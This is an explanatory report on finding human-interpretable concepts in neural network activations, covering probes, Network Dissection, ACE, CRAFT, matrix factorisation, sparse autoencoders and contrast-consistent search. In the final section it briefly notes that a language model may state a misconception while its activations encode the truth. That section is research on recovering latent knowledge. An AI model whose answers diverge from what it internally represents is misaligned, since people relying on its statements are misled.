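# Finding human-interpretable concepts in a neural network's hidden layers from raw activations alone

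## What raw activations are and what it means to use only them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its developers choose the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers between input and output will mean. Interpretability is the field that studies what networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Researchers in the field have long hoped that these intermediate numbers contain concepts people would recognise, such as stripes or legal language, and that a search for patterns could find them without anyone specifying which concepts to look for. How realistic this is depends heavily on what counts as using only the numbers.

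### The table of activations

A layer between input and output is a hidden layer. It consists of units, or neurons, each of which produces one number for a given input, and the list of those numbers is the activation vector. Running many inputs through the network and stacking the vectors gives a table. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define it as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. In a language model a row usually belongs to a single token (a word or part of a word), and in an image model it may belong to one patch of the picture. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of columns. An invented layer with two is enough to fix the ideas:

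| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a zebra | 4 | 3 |
| Photo of a striped shirt | 3 | 4 |
| Photo of a brown horse | 1 | 0 |
| Photo of a white wall | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a point in a plane, and a direction is a fixed vector in that plane. A row's projection is how far it extends along a direction of length 1, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the zebra's projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, the shirt's is 5.0, the horse's is 0.6 and the wall's is 0.8. If the direction stands for stripes, these numbers measure how strongly each photo registers as striped. A group is a set of rows that lie close together. The zebra and the shirt are about 1.4 apart, as are the horse and the wall, while every other pair is more than 4 apart.

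Researchers often replace the vectors with something simpler and measure the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the simpler version reproduces. A perfect score is 1. In the toy table, the squared distances of the rows from their average, (2, 2), add up to 20. Replacing each row with the average of its group, (3.5, 3.5) or (0.5, 0.5), leaves a squared error of 2, so the explained variance is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Explained variance counts all variation equally, whether or not the network depends on it, and what a reconstruction leaves out can matter a good deal. In 2024 Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions built from 16 million directions. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues,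 2025).

The columns of the table, one per unit, don't necessarily have individual meanings. Their order is arbitrary, and in some layers so are the columns themselves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that if you apply an invertible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that come next, the model computes exactly what it did before, although every column has changed. This doesn't work where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so there is more reason to expect a single unit to have its own meaning there. Which case applies depends on the architecture, which a researcher normally knows from a source other than the table.

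### Concepts, features and crowded layers

From here on, a concept is a property of inputs that a person can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "legal text". A feature is a quantity that the network's own computation uses, whether or not anyone can name it. Concepts and features don't always match. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who looks for the concept "fish" in such a model may well find a direction that tracks it, even though the feature the model uses is partly human hands. A network can also use a feature that people don't readily recognise. A small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

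Papers use "feature" and "concept" inconsistently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things called features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "concept" to include reusable units of information that human vocabulary doesn't describe. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people understand, but were wary because AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might learn a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. The narrower usage in this report has a practical advantage because it lets us say that a search found a good concept even if the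 network never uses it.

A polysemantic unit is a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts, such as dog snouts and car bonnets. Its column of the table is hard to interpret because a high value could indicate any of them. Elhage and colleagues reported that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match one clean feature.

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, with only a few features active at once. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a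 pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an input with one feature at strength 1 also registers about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. A nonlinear step can set the negative readings to zero, but the positive ones remain as errors unless they are filtered out. Rare features are seldom active together, which limits this interference, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

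It is less certain that large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. If the hypothesis holds, it rules out some simple searches, because classical methods for summarising a table return at most as many directions as the table has columns. This limit is a large part of why the field turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each vector from a few entries of a much longer list of directions.

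### Searching with labels

The most direct way to find a concept in a hidden layer is to supply examples of it. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a concept from activation vectors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a well-known variant, the concept activation vector (CAV). To get one for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things (in some of the experiments, 30 images) and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activation vectors. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. In notation close to that of Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, it is the vector *c* that, together with an offset *b*,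 minimises

Σⱼ L(yⱼ, f(xⱼ) · c + b)

where f(xⱼ) is the activation vector of input j, yⱼ is 1 for a striped example and 0 for any other, and L is a penalty for classifying wrongly. In the toy table, the widest gap between striped and unstriped rows lies across the line where the two units sum to 4. The CAV therefore points along (1, 1), very close to the direction in the worked example.

To test whether the network uses the concept, Kim and colleagues used gradients to calculate whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise the network's score for "zebra". They then took the share of zebra pictures for which it would. Because even a random set of images yields a CAV, they retrained the classifier, typically 500 times against different random photographs, and kept only concepts whose effect stayed consistent. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) examines how the results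 depend on that sampling and on chance in the classifier's training.

A vector learned from labeled examples can also pick up other features those examples share. When Kim and colleagues used a concept activation vector (CAV) for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. The classifier had learned whatever separated its example photos from random ones, and that apparently included suits.

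Sharkey and colleagues see two further limits to probes. A probe finds only concepts that somebody already thought to look for and could define well enough to collect good data. It also detects correlation, so it can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Searching without labels is attractive mainly because it avoids the first limit, but it is still subject to the second.

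### Finding, naming and checking

An analyst who trains a probe chooses the concept at the start, so the result already has a name. Without labels, the analyst has to propose a direction or a group (finding), say what it stands for (naming), and test whether the network uses it (checking). Sharkey and colleagues call the corresponding steps decomposition, description and validation, and complain that researchers have regularly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

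People usually name a direction by looking at the inputs with the largest projections onto it. In the toy table those are the shirt and the zebra, so a person would write down "stripes", although "high contrast" fits just as well. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators gave the same directions dramatically different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Older work on image networks had found that people can often find a plausible interpretation even for arbitrarily chosen directions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) makes the related point that being able to label something does not establish what role it plays in the computation.

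An easy way to check a name is to use it to predict projections on new inputs, but this doesn't show whether the network uses the direction. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations in the middle of a run and watch the output, which requires the later layers. One way is to add the direction to the activations, which is known as steering. So, strictly speaking, finding a direction is the only one of the three tasks that can be done with activation vectors alone.

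### Why the vectors carry no names

Without its left-hand column, the toy table is just four rows of two numbers. A language model given two contracts, a recipe and a love letter could have produced the same eight numbers. No algorithm that receives only the numbers can answer "stripes" in one case and "legal text" in the other, because its input is identical in both. It can still find structure, such as that two of the rows resemble each other and so do the other two.

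In a large table, though, the structure can be distinctive enough to help identify what the vectors represent. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text embeddings, which are an encoder model's final outputs for whole passages rather than hidden-layer activations. The study treated one set of vectors as coming from unknown texts and an unknown encoder, and trained a translator to map them into the space of a second encoder that could be queried freely. The training used no matching pairs. It pushed translated vectors to resemble the second encoder's own statistically, to keep their relations to one another, and to return close to the originals when translated back. Between text encoders, on the kind of text used in training, the translator's output was closest to the right vector among 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100% of cases. For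 some pairs of encoders, the translated vectors were enough to recover some information from as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails. The method is fragile. On medical records, the share of correct matches ranged from 1 to 100% depending on the pair. With 10,000 source vectors instead of a million, it fell from 92% to 1% for one pair.

So the researchers recovered content from vectors that came without their documents, but they got the meaning from the second encoder, whose inputs they knew. They also knew that the hidden documents were English text, and they relied on different encoders arranging meanings in much the same way.

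Someone also has to choose the inputs that make up the table's rows. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), which deals with comparing networks, argues that the selection and grouping of inputs is "the object the procedure operates on" rather than a detail of it. No method can find stripes in a table built from photographs of plain walls. Sharkey and colleagues describe a real case in which sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

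### What a method may add

The cases ahead differ mainly in what they add to the vectors and which of the three tasks they add it for. The list below is the standard for assessing each case.

| Added to the vectors | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The inputs behind them | A way to look up which images or passages score highest, and so to propose a name |
| An assumption about form | A target for the search, such as tight groups, or sparsity (few directions active at once) |
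| Paired inputs | A contrast, such as a statement and its negation, that isolates what differs within the pair |
| Labels | The concept itself, chosen in advance |
| A language model's knowledge | Candidate names in words, without a person reading the examples |
| Gradients | The sensitivity of the output to a small step along a direction |
| Weights | The way the network computes the vectors, or reads them afterwards |
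| Later layers | The effect on the output of changing the vectors during a run |

Using only raw activations means using no labels, gradients, weights or later layers. The search still needs an assumption about what form a concept takes. In the toy table, moving each row to the nearest point on the line through the average row along (1, 1) puts the rows at (3.5, 3.5) and (0.5, 0.5). These are the two group averages from before, so the explained variance is again 0.9. Because both descriptions fit the eight numbers equally well, the researcher's choice of method determines whether the layer is described as holding one graded property or two kinds of thing. Yeh and colleagues cite a result that a completely unsupervised search cannot derive meaningful hidden variables without built-in assumptions. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) construct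 different sets of concepts that produce the same distribution of activations, which is the problem of identifiability.

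## Image classifiers: single units, clusters and matrix factors

The simplest assumption about the form of concepts is that each column of the table already stands for one. Researchers then only have to name and check the concepts. In most early work on image classifiers, they picked a unit, looked up the images with the highest values in its column, and described what those images had in common. Later they tried groups of similar vectors, and then sums of several directions. The classifiers in these studies are old, but researchers still use the techniques as baselines for newer methods and sometimes as components of them.

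### Single units and random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random directions in activation space. The usual method finds the images x that maximise φ(x) · eᵢ, where φ(x) is the activation vector and eᵢ is the direction of unit i's axis. They compared these images with the ones found by replacing eᵢ with a random direction, which mixes all the units. They used a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier from 2012. Among the digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. With AlexNet, the photographs for random directions looked about as coherent as those for single units. The researchers concluded that meaning belongs to the space as a whole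 and that the unit axes have no special role.

If this were true, meaningful directions would be everywhere in the raw activations, but being able to name one would be no evidence that a search had found anything. The evidence for the claim was weak, because the researchers judged rows of pictures by eye, without a count of how many directions passed or failed.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection with a score. They assembled Broden, a set of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts of objects and whole scenes. In most of the images, the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. A unit in a convolutional network produces one number for each position on a coarse grid over the image, so its activations form a map that a computer can compare with the labelled pixels.

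For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that only 0.5% of its values across the whole image set exceeded. They enlarged the map to the size of the image, marked the region above the threshold, and compared it with the region of each concept, using a ratio called intersection over union:

IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

They added up both counts over the image set before dividing. The concept with the highest score became the unit's label if that score was above 0.04. To summarise a layer, they counted the different concepts assigned to at least one unit, and called this the number of unique detectors.

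A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds because a unit's region covers only 0.5% of positions. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, even a unit whose region lay entirely inside the concept would score only about 0.1. If the two regions were equally large, they would need to share only about 8% of their area to reach the threshold. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

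They then asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes, raters had accepted human-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. Among those units, other raters judged 71% of the automatic labels to be descriptive, against 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden had few words for simple patterns. The algorithm can only choose labels that are in Broden. For one unit, it chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

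Bau and colleagues used this score to test the claim about random directions. They multiplied every activation vector in that last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles but makes each new column a mixture of the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as the original units. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the size of the rotation.

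The rotation loses no information, because later layers can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from rotated activations, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They reinitialised and retrained the top layers of an AlexNet whose accuracy was 50.3%. It reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both. So good performance doesn't require units with recognisable meanings, and their presence reflects how training arranged this particular layer.

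An example from Zhou and colleagues suggests why random directions had looked so good in 2013. For some concepts, such as "head", the top images for a direction in the rotated space looked highly consistent, but the direction's overlap score across the whole image set was lower than the best unit's. Top images show only a direction's strongest activations, and a person can find a theme in them that doesn't hold for weaker ones. Top images are therefore a poor way to compare directions, though they are a reasonable source of names.

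The advantage of single units isn't universal. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. The training task also mattered. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and a network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer produced more unique detectors, but a further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

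Network Dissection needs no gradients or later layers, and it takes the individual units as given instead of searching for directions. To name the units, however, it needs a very large amount of human labelling as well as the raw activations. It also doesn't show that the network uses a unit in the way its label suggests. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a follow-up, went further toward showing this by manipulating units as well as observing them, in both image classifiers and networks that generate images.

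### Clustering image segments

The rotation test compared individual units with random directions, so it did not show whether carefully chosen combinations of units would do better than either. Bau and colleagues expected some concepts to involve several units at once. Methods that use the whole activation vector can look for such concepts. Clustering is a natural choice, and it assumes that examples of the same concept produce vectors that lie close together.

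In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues built a method called ACE on this assumption, to avoid the hand-picked examples that concept activation vectors require. ACE takes a trained classifier and a set of images from one class, such as police vans, and returns groups of image fragments. They tested it on Inception-V3, a photograph classifier, using 100 of its 1,000 classes and 50 images per class.

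Ghorbani and colleagues first used a standard algorithm to divide each image into segments of similar pixels. They did this at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that some segments would show textures and others parts or whole objects. This produced up to 7,250 segments per class. They then enlarged each segment to the classifier's input size, filled the surrounding space with grey, and recorded the activation vector in one of the later layers.

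They then sorted the vectors into 25 groups with k-means. The algorithm starts with 25 provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They kept only the 40 segments nearest each centre and discarded groups that were too small or came from only a few images. A patch of unusual grass in a single photograph can produce a tight group of segments that has little to do with police vans.

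The last step is to rank the groups by importance with Kim and colleagues' gradient test, which takes the segments in each group as examples of a concept.

In human tests, thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. In another test, participants compared four segments from one group with four random segments from the same class, and chose the group as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When they described their choice in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. ACE had already discarded the worst-fitting segments before these tests, so the results are better evidence about the cores of the clusters than about how well 25 groups describe everything in the layer. Participants also agreed much less on names than on which pictures belonged together.

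Ghorbani and colleagues tested the importance of concepts by adding and removing image segments. The five top-ranked concepts were enough to recover about 80% of the classifier's original accuracy, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. They also pasted segments from the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages, even though the segments were not in their natural arrangement.

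Some of the rankings were surprising. For basketball, players' jerseys ranked as the most important concept, above the ball. The method found this without anyone having to suspect in advance that jerseys mattered. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images and found jerseys in 48, so the network had learned a real regularity in its data.

ACE sometimes returned groups that made little sense, although none of these ranked among the top five for their class. It also returned apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't say whether the network treats these differently or the clustering had split one concept.

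ACE uses no concept labels, but only its k-means step works from raw activations alone. Class labels determine which images go in. The segmentation algorithm works on pixels and restricts concepts to connected patches of an image, so ACE is unlikely to find a property like "two people facing each other". People name the concepts, and ranking them requires gradients from the later layers.

### One formula for three methods

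K-means also assigns each segment to exactly one group, so a segment that shows a wheel on asphalt can be grouped with wheels or with asphalt, but not both. A less restrictive approach describes each activation vector as a sum of several directions.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that clustering and this approach are versions of the same problem. Let A be the table of activations, with n rows and p columns. The aim is to find two smaller tables, U and C, such that

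A ≈ UCᵀ

C has p rows and k columns, and each of its columns is a direction that may represent a concept. U has n rows and k columns, and row i lists how much of each direction goes into activation vector i. A method looks for the U and C that minimise the sum of the squared differences between A and UCᵀ. Three well-known methods differ only in what they allow U and C to contain:

| Method | Constraint | What happens to an activation vector |
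|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The average of its group replaces it |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The columns of C are perpendicular and have length 1 | It becomes a sum of directions, with positive or negative amounts |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U and C contain no negative numbers | It becomes a sum of parts that can add up but never cancel |

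Sparse autoencoders also fit the formula. They use a small network to compute U and allow only a few nonzero entries in each row.

A made-up example shows how much the constraint matters. Suppose a layer has three units, and four image patches produce the vectors (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 3), (2, 3, 5) and (4, 0, 4). Suppose also that fur contributes (1, 0, 1) and grass contributes (0, 1, 1). The third unit responds to both, so it is polysemantic. The vectors are then exact sums of the two parts:

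| Patch | Amount of fur | Amount of grass |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 3, 5) | 2 | 3 |
| (4, 0, 4) | 4 | 0 |

NMF with k = 2 recovers these two directions, up to order and scale, and explains all the variance. It recovers them because the table includes patches of pure fur and pure grass. If every patch were a mixture, other pairs of non-negative directions would fit equally well.

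K-means with two groups puts (2, 0, 2) and (4, 0, 4) together and replaces both with their average, (3, 0, 3). It puts the mixed patch (2, 3, 5) with the grass patch (0, 3, 3) and replaces both with (1, 3, 4). The explained variance drops to 0.64. More importantly, anyone who looked at the second group would see grass in both patches and label the group "grass". They couldn't tell from the result that one of the patches contains as much fur as the first patch in the table.

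PCA, which normally subtracts the average row first, also rebuilds the four vectors perfectly with two directions. Its first direction is roughly (0.65, −0.75, −0.10), which is high for fur and low for grass. PCA can't return the original fur and grass directions, because they are 60 degrees apart and PCA's directions must be perpendicular. So a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the directions are the ones a person would want.

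Fel and colleagues point out further weaknesses of PCA. Because it finds directions of variation, it may miss the dog's head in a set of pictures that all show one. It can also reconstruct activations with negative values in layers that never produce any. K-means, as the example shows, cannot represent a combination. Fel and colleagues regard NMF as a good compromise, and their measurements mostly support this. On the classifier ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. When they reran the methods on different subsets of the data, the directions changed most for PCA, with an instability score of 0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means.

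The methods would also respond differently to a rotation of the table. K-means and PCA depend only on distances and angles, so they would find the same groups and directions, rotated with everything else. NMF would not, because it requires non-negative numbers and a rotation usually introduces negative ones. For the same reason, it can't be applied directly to a layer with negative activations. NMF uses the axes that the rotation test found to be special, which may be part of why people find its directions easy to interpret.

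### CRAFT and its user study

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) used NMF in *CRAFT* to address several problems they saw with ACE. Each segment could belong to only one cluster, discarding outliers might lose information, and filling the space around a segment with a fixed colour could produce misleading activations. CRAFT replaces the segments with rectangular crops, enlarged to the normal input size. Many modern classifiers are trained with crops, so these inputs are more like their training data.

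To explain a class such as "chain saw", CRAFT collects the images that the network classifies as chain saws, correctly or not. It runs crops of these images through the network, averages each unit's values over the positions in the crop, and factors the resulting table with NMF. People can look at the crops with the largest amounts of each direction. For "chain saw", Fel and colleagues recognised the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. To analyse a new image, CRAFT keeps the directions C fixed and solves for the non-negative amounts that best rebuild the image's activation vector.

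Late layers tend to merge different concepts that belong to the same class. When a direction is hard to understand, CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factors their activations at an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested this by asking 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other volunteers to pick out which of five crops came from a different concept within the same class. Experts succeeded 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The others improved from 61% to 67%. Guessing would score 20%, so the concepts were clearly coherent, though far from obvious. These figures aren't directly comparable with ACE's 99%, because the tests used different pictures, participants and numbers of choices.

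To find out which concepts matter to the network, CRAFT changes their amounts and watches the output. It multiplies each amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation vector, and runs it through the later layers. In the example above, multiplying the grass in (2, 3, 5) by 0 and leaving the fur alone would give (2, 0, 2). CRAFT repeats this with many random combinations and calculates the total Sobol index of each concept i:

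Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the i-th)] ÷ Var(Y)

Y is the network's output. The numerator is the average variation in Y that remains when every other concept is held fixed, so the index also counts effects that concept i has only in combination with others. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this ranking than with ACE's gradient-based ranking.

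The main user study tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. It used an existing benchmark with three tasks: a husky-or-wolf classifier with a hidden bias, a classifier of leaves that non-experts struggle to tell apart, and a red-fox-or-kit-fox classifier whose mistakes are hard to understand. Participants saw images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

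| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The heatmap methods highlight important regions of an image without showing what is in them. Full CRAFT also shows where each concept appears, so the concepts-only version is a fairer comparison with ACE. On the first task, people with CRAFT's explanations predicted the classifier's answers correctly 97% of the time by the second session, compared with 66% for people without any. On the leaves, CRAFT was barely better than a good heatmap. On the foxes, no method helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation. I would put more weight on this test than on the odd-one-out tests, since a set of concepts can be coherent and still reveal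 little about the network's decisions.

CRAFT's factoring step uses only activation vectors, but the images that supply them are selected using the network's predictions. People name the concepts, the later layers are used to rank them, and the heatmaps that locate them require gradients. ICE, a related method from 2021, also factors activations with NMF but calculates importance more simply. It multiplies the average amount of a concept in an image by a number calculated from the classifier's weights for the class, as *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes.

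### Comparisons with newer dictionaries

Recent studies compare these methods with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), usually on larger vision models whose activations can be negative. Plain NMF can't handle negative activations, so researchers use variants. Semi-NMF keeps the amounts non-negative but lets the directions contain negative numbers, and convex NMF builds each direction as a weighted average of real activation vectors.

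In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested both variants on DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. They measured how much variance 2,000 directions explained and how closely the directions from one run matched those from another, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In a separate test, they made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether any single direction could be used to detect a given object.

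| Method | Explained variance | Match between runs | Accuracy on collages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Convex NMF | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Standard SAE (TopK) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The standard SAE reconstructed the activations much better than the older methods, but it gave substantially different directions each time. On the collages it did no better than semi-NMF, while k-means scored 0.77 and PCA 0.80. These scores are less impressive than they look because, if each object appears equally often, always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20.

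The relaxed archetypal SAE did well on all three measures, and part of its design comes from clustering. Fel and colleagues first ran k-means to summarise the activations as 32,000 centres. They then required each direction to be a weighted average of those centres, apart from a small correction. This keeps the directions close to activations the model produces.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for SAEs. The study fitted each method to activations from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, without using labels. It then looked for the single direction or cluster that best matched each of the labels people had given to objects in a second image set, such as "person" and "toilet". A basic SAE had a reasonably good match for 26% of the labels, compared with 8% for PCA and semi-NMF and 3% for k-means.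 The best SAE variant reached 58%.

The gap between PCA and the SAE may partly come from size. PCA had at most 1,024 directions, while the SAE had 16,384 and so had many more chances to match a label. Size can't explain the result for k-means, which also had 16,384 clusters. The patches closest to its best clusters were slightly purer than the SAE's top patches, at 80% against 75%. A likely explanation is that k-means split each object across many small clusters, each fairly pure but none covering the whole concept. Beattie and colleagues also found that SAEs recovered common body parts more reliably than rare ones in a collection of fish photographs.

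Which older method works best depends on the purpose. *FACE* (2025) reports that ACE did substantially worse than ICE and CRAFT in tests that added and removed concepts and measured the effect on a classifier. FACE itself did best overall, but it uses the network's predictions in the factoring step, so even its search for directions uses more than raw activations. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) reached a different conclusion for a classifier that represents objects as three-dimensional volumes. All three methods kept the classifier's accuracy above 99%, and the researchers chose k-means because it gave the sparsest and most faithful concepts.

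ACE's basic method is also still in use. *CBM-Bench* (2026) includes the D-CBM method, which cuts images into segments with a modern segmentation model, represents each segment with features from the image-and-text model CLIP, and groups the segments with k-means.

Many sets of directions can fit the same activations equally well, so better reconstruction is not enough to decide which set to trust. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose using concepts learned from human labels as a partial reference and checking whether adding together a few directions found without labels can reproduce them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also uses labels for evaluation. It selects dictionary entries using 50 training images per category, then tests how well those entries detect categories ranging from foods to facial expressions.

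## Searching for a truth direction without labels

ACE and CRAFT find the groups or directions that best fit the activations, and people interpret them afterwards. Sometimes a researcher wants to find a particular concept but has no reliable labels for it. Truth is the best-known example. A language model may repeat a common misconception even though its activations distinguish true statements from false ones, and nobody can label examples for a probe when the questions are ones people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth direction in unlabelled activations. In a companion post on AI alignment, Burns argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might one day recover knowledge from a model that humans don't have.

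### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It starts from yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", without their answers. Burns and colleagues wrote out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once followed by "No" (x⁻). They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each.

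The two vectors in a pair differ for at least two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and did the same for the "No" vectors. The difference in truth remains as long as the right answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no.

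They then trained a linear read-out,

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

where φ(x) is the normalised activation vector, θ is the direction, b is an offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is meant to be the probability that text x is true. An ordinary probe would compare p(x) with a label. CCS instead looks for the θ and b that minimise the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

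The first term measures consistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence, and is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Four examples show why the loss needs both:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
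| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The confidence term penalises a read-out that always gives 0.5, which is perfectly consistent but useless. A read-out that marks everything as false is confident but inconsistent, because it gives both "Yes" and "No" a low probability for the same question. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 in the first row, and predicts "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

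The last row has the same loss as the first although it gives the opposite answer, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They also described a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so the sentence that joins them with "and" must be false, and whichever side it falls on means "false". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used such conjunctions in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

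### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which included tests of review sentiment, article topics, common sense and reading comprehension. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly without examples, and with a probe trained on labels. The averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

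| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Variation between prompts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, adjusted to give each answer equally often | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Labelled probe | 83.7 | 2.4 |

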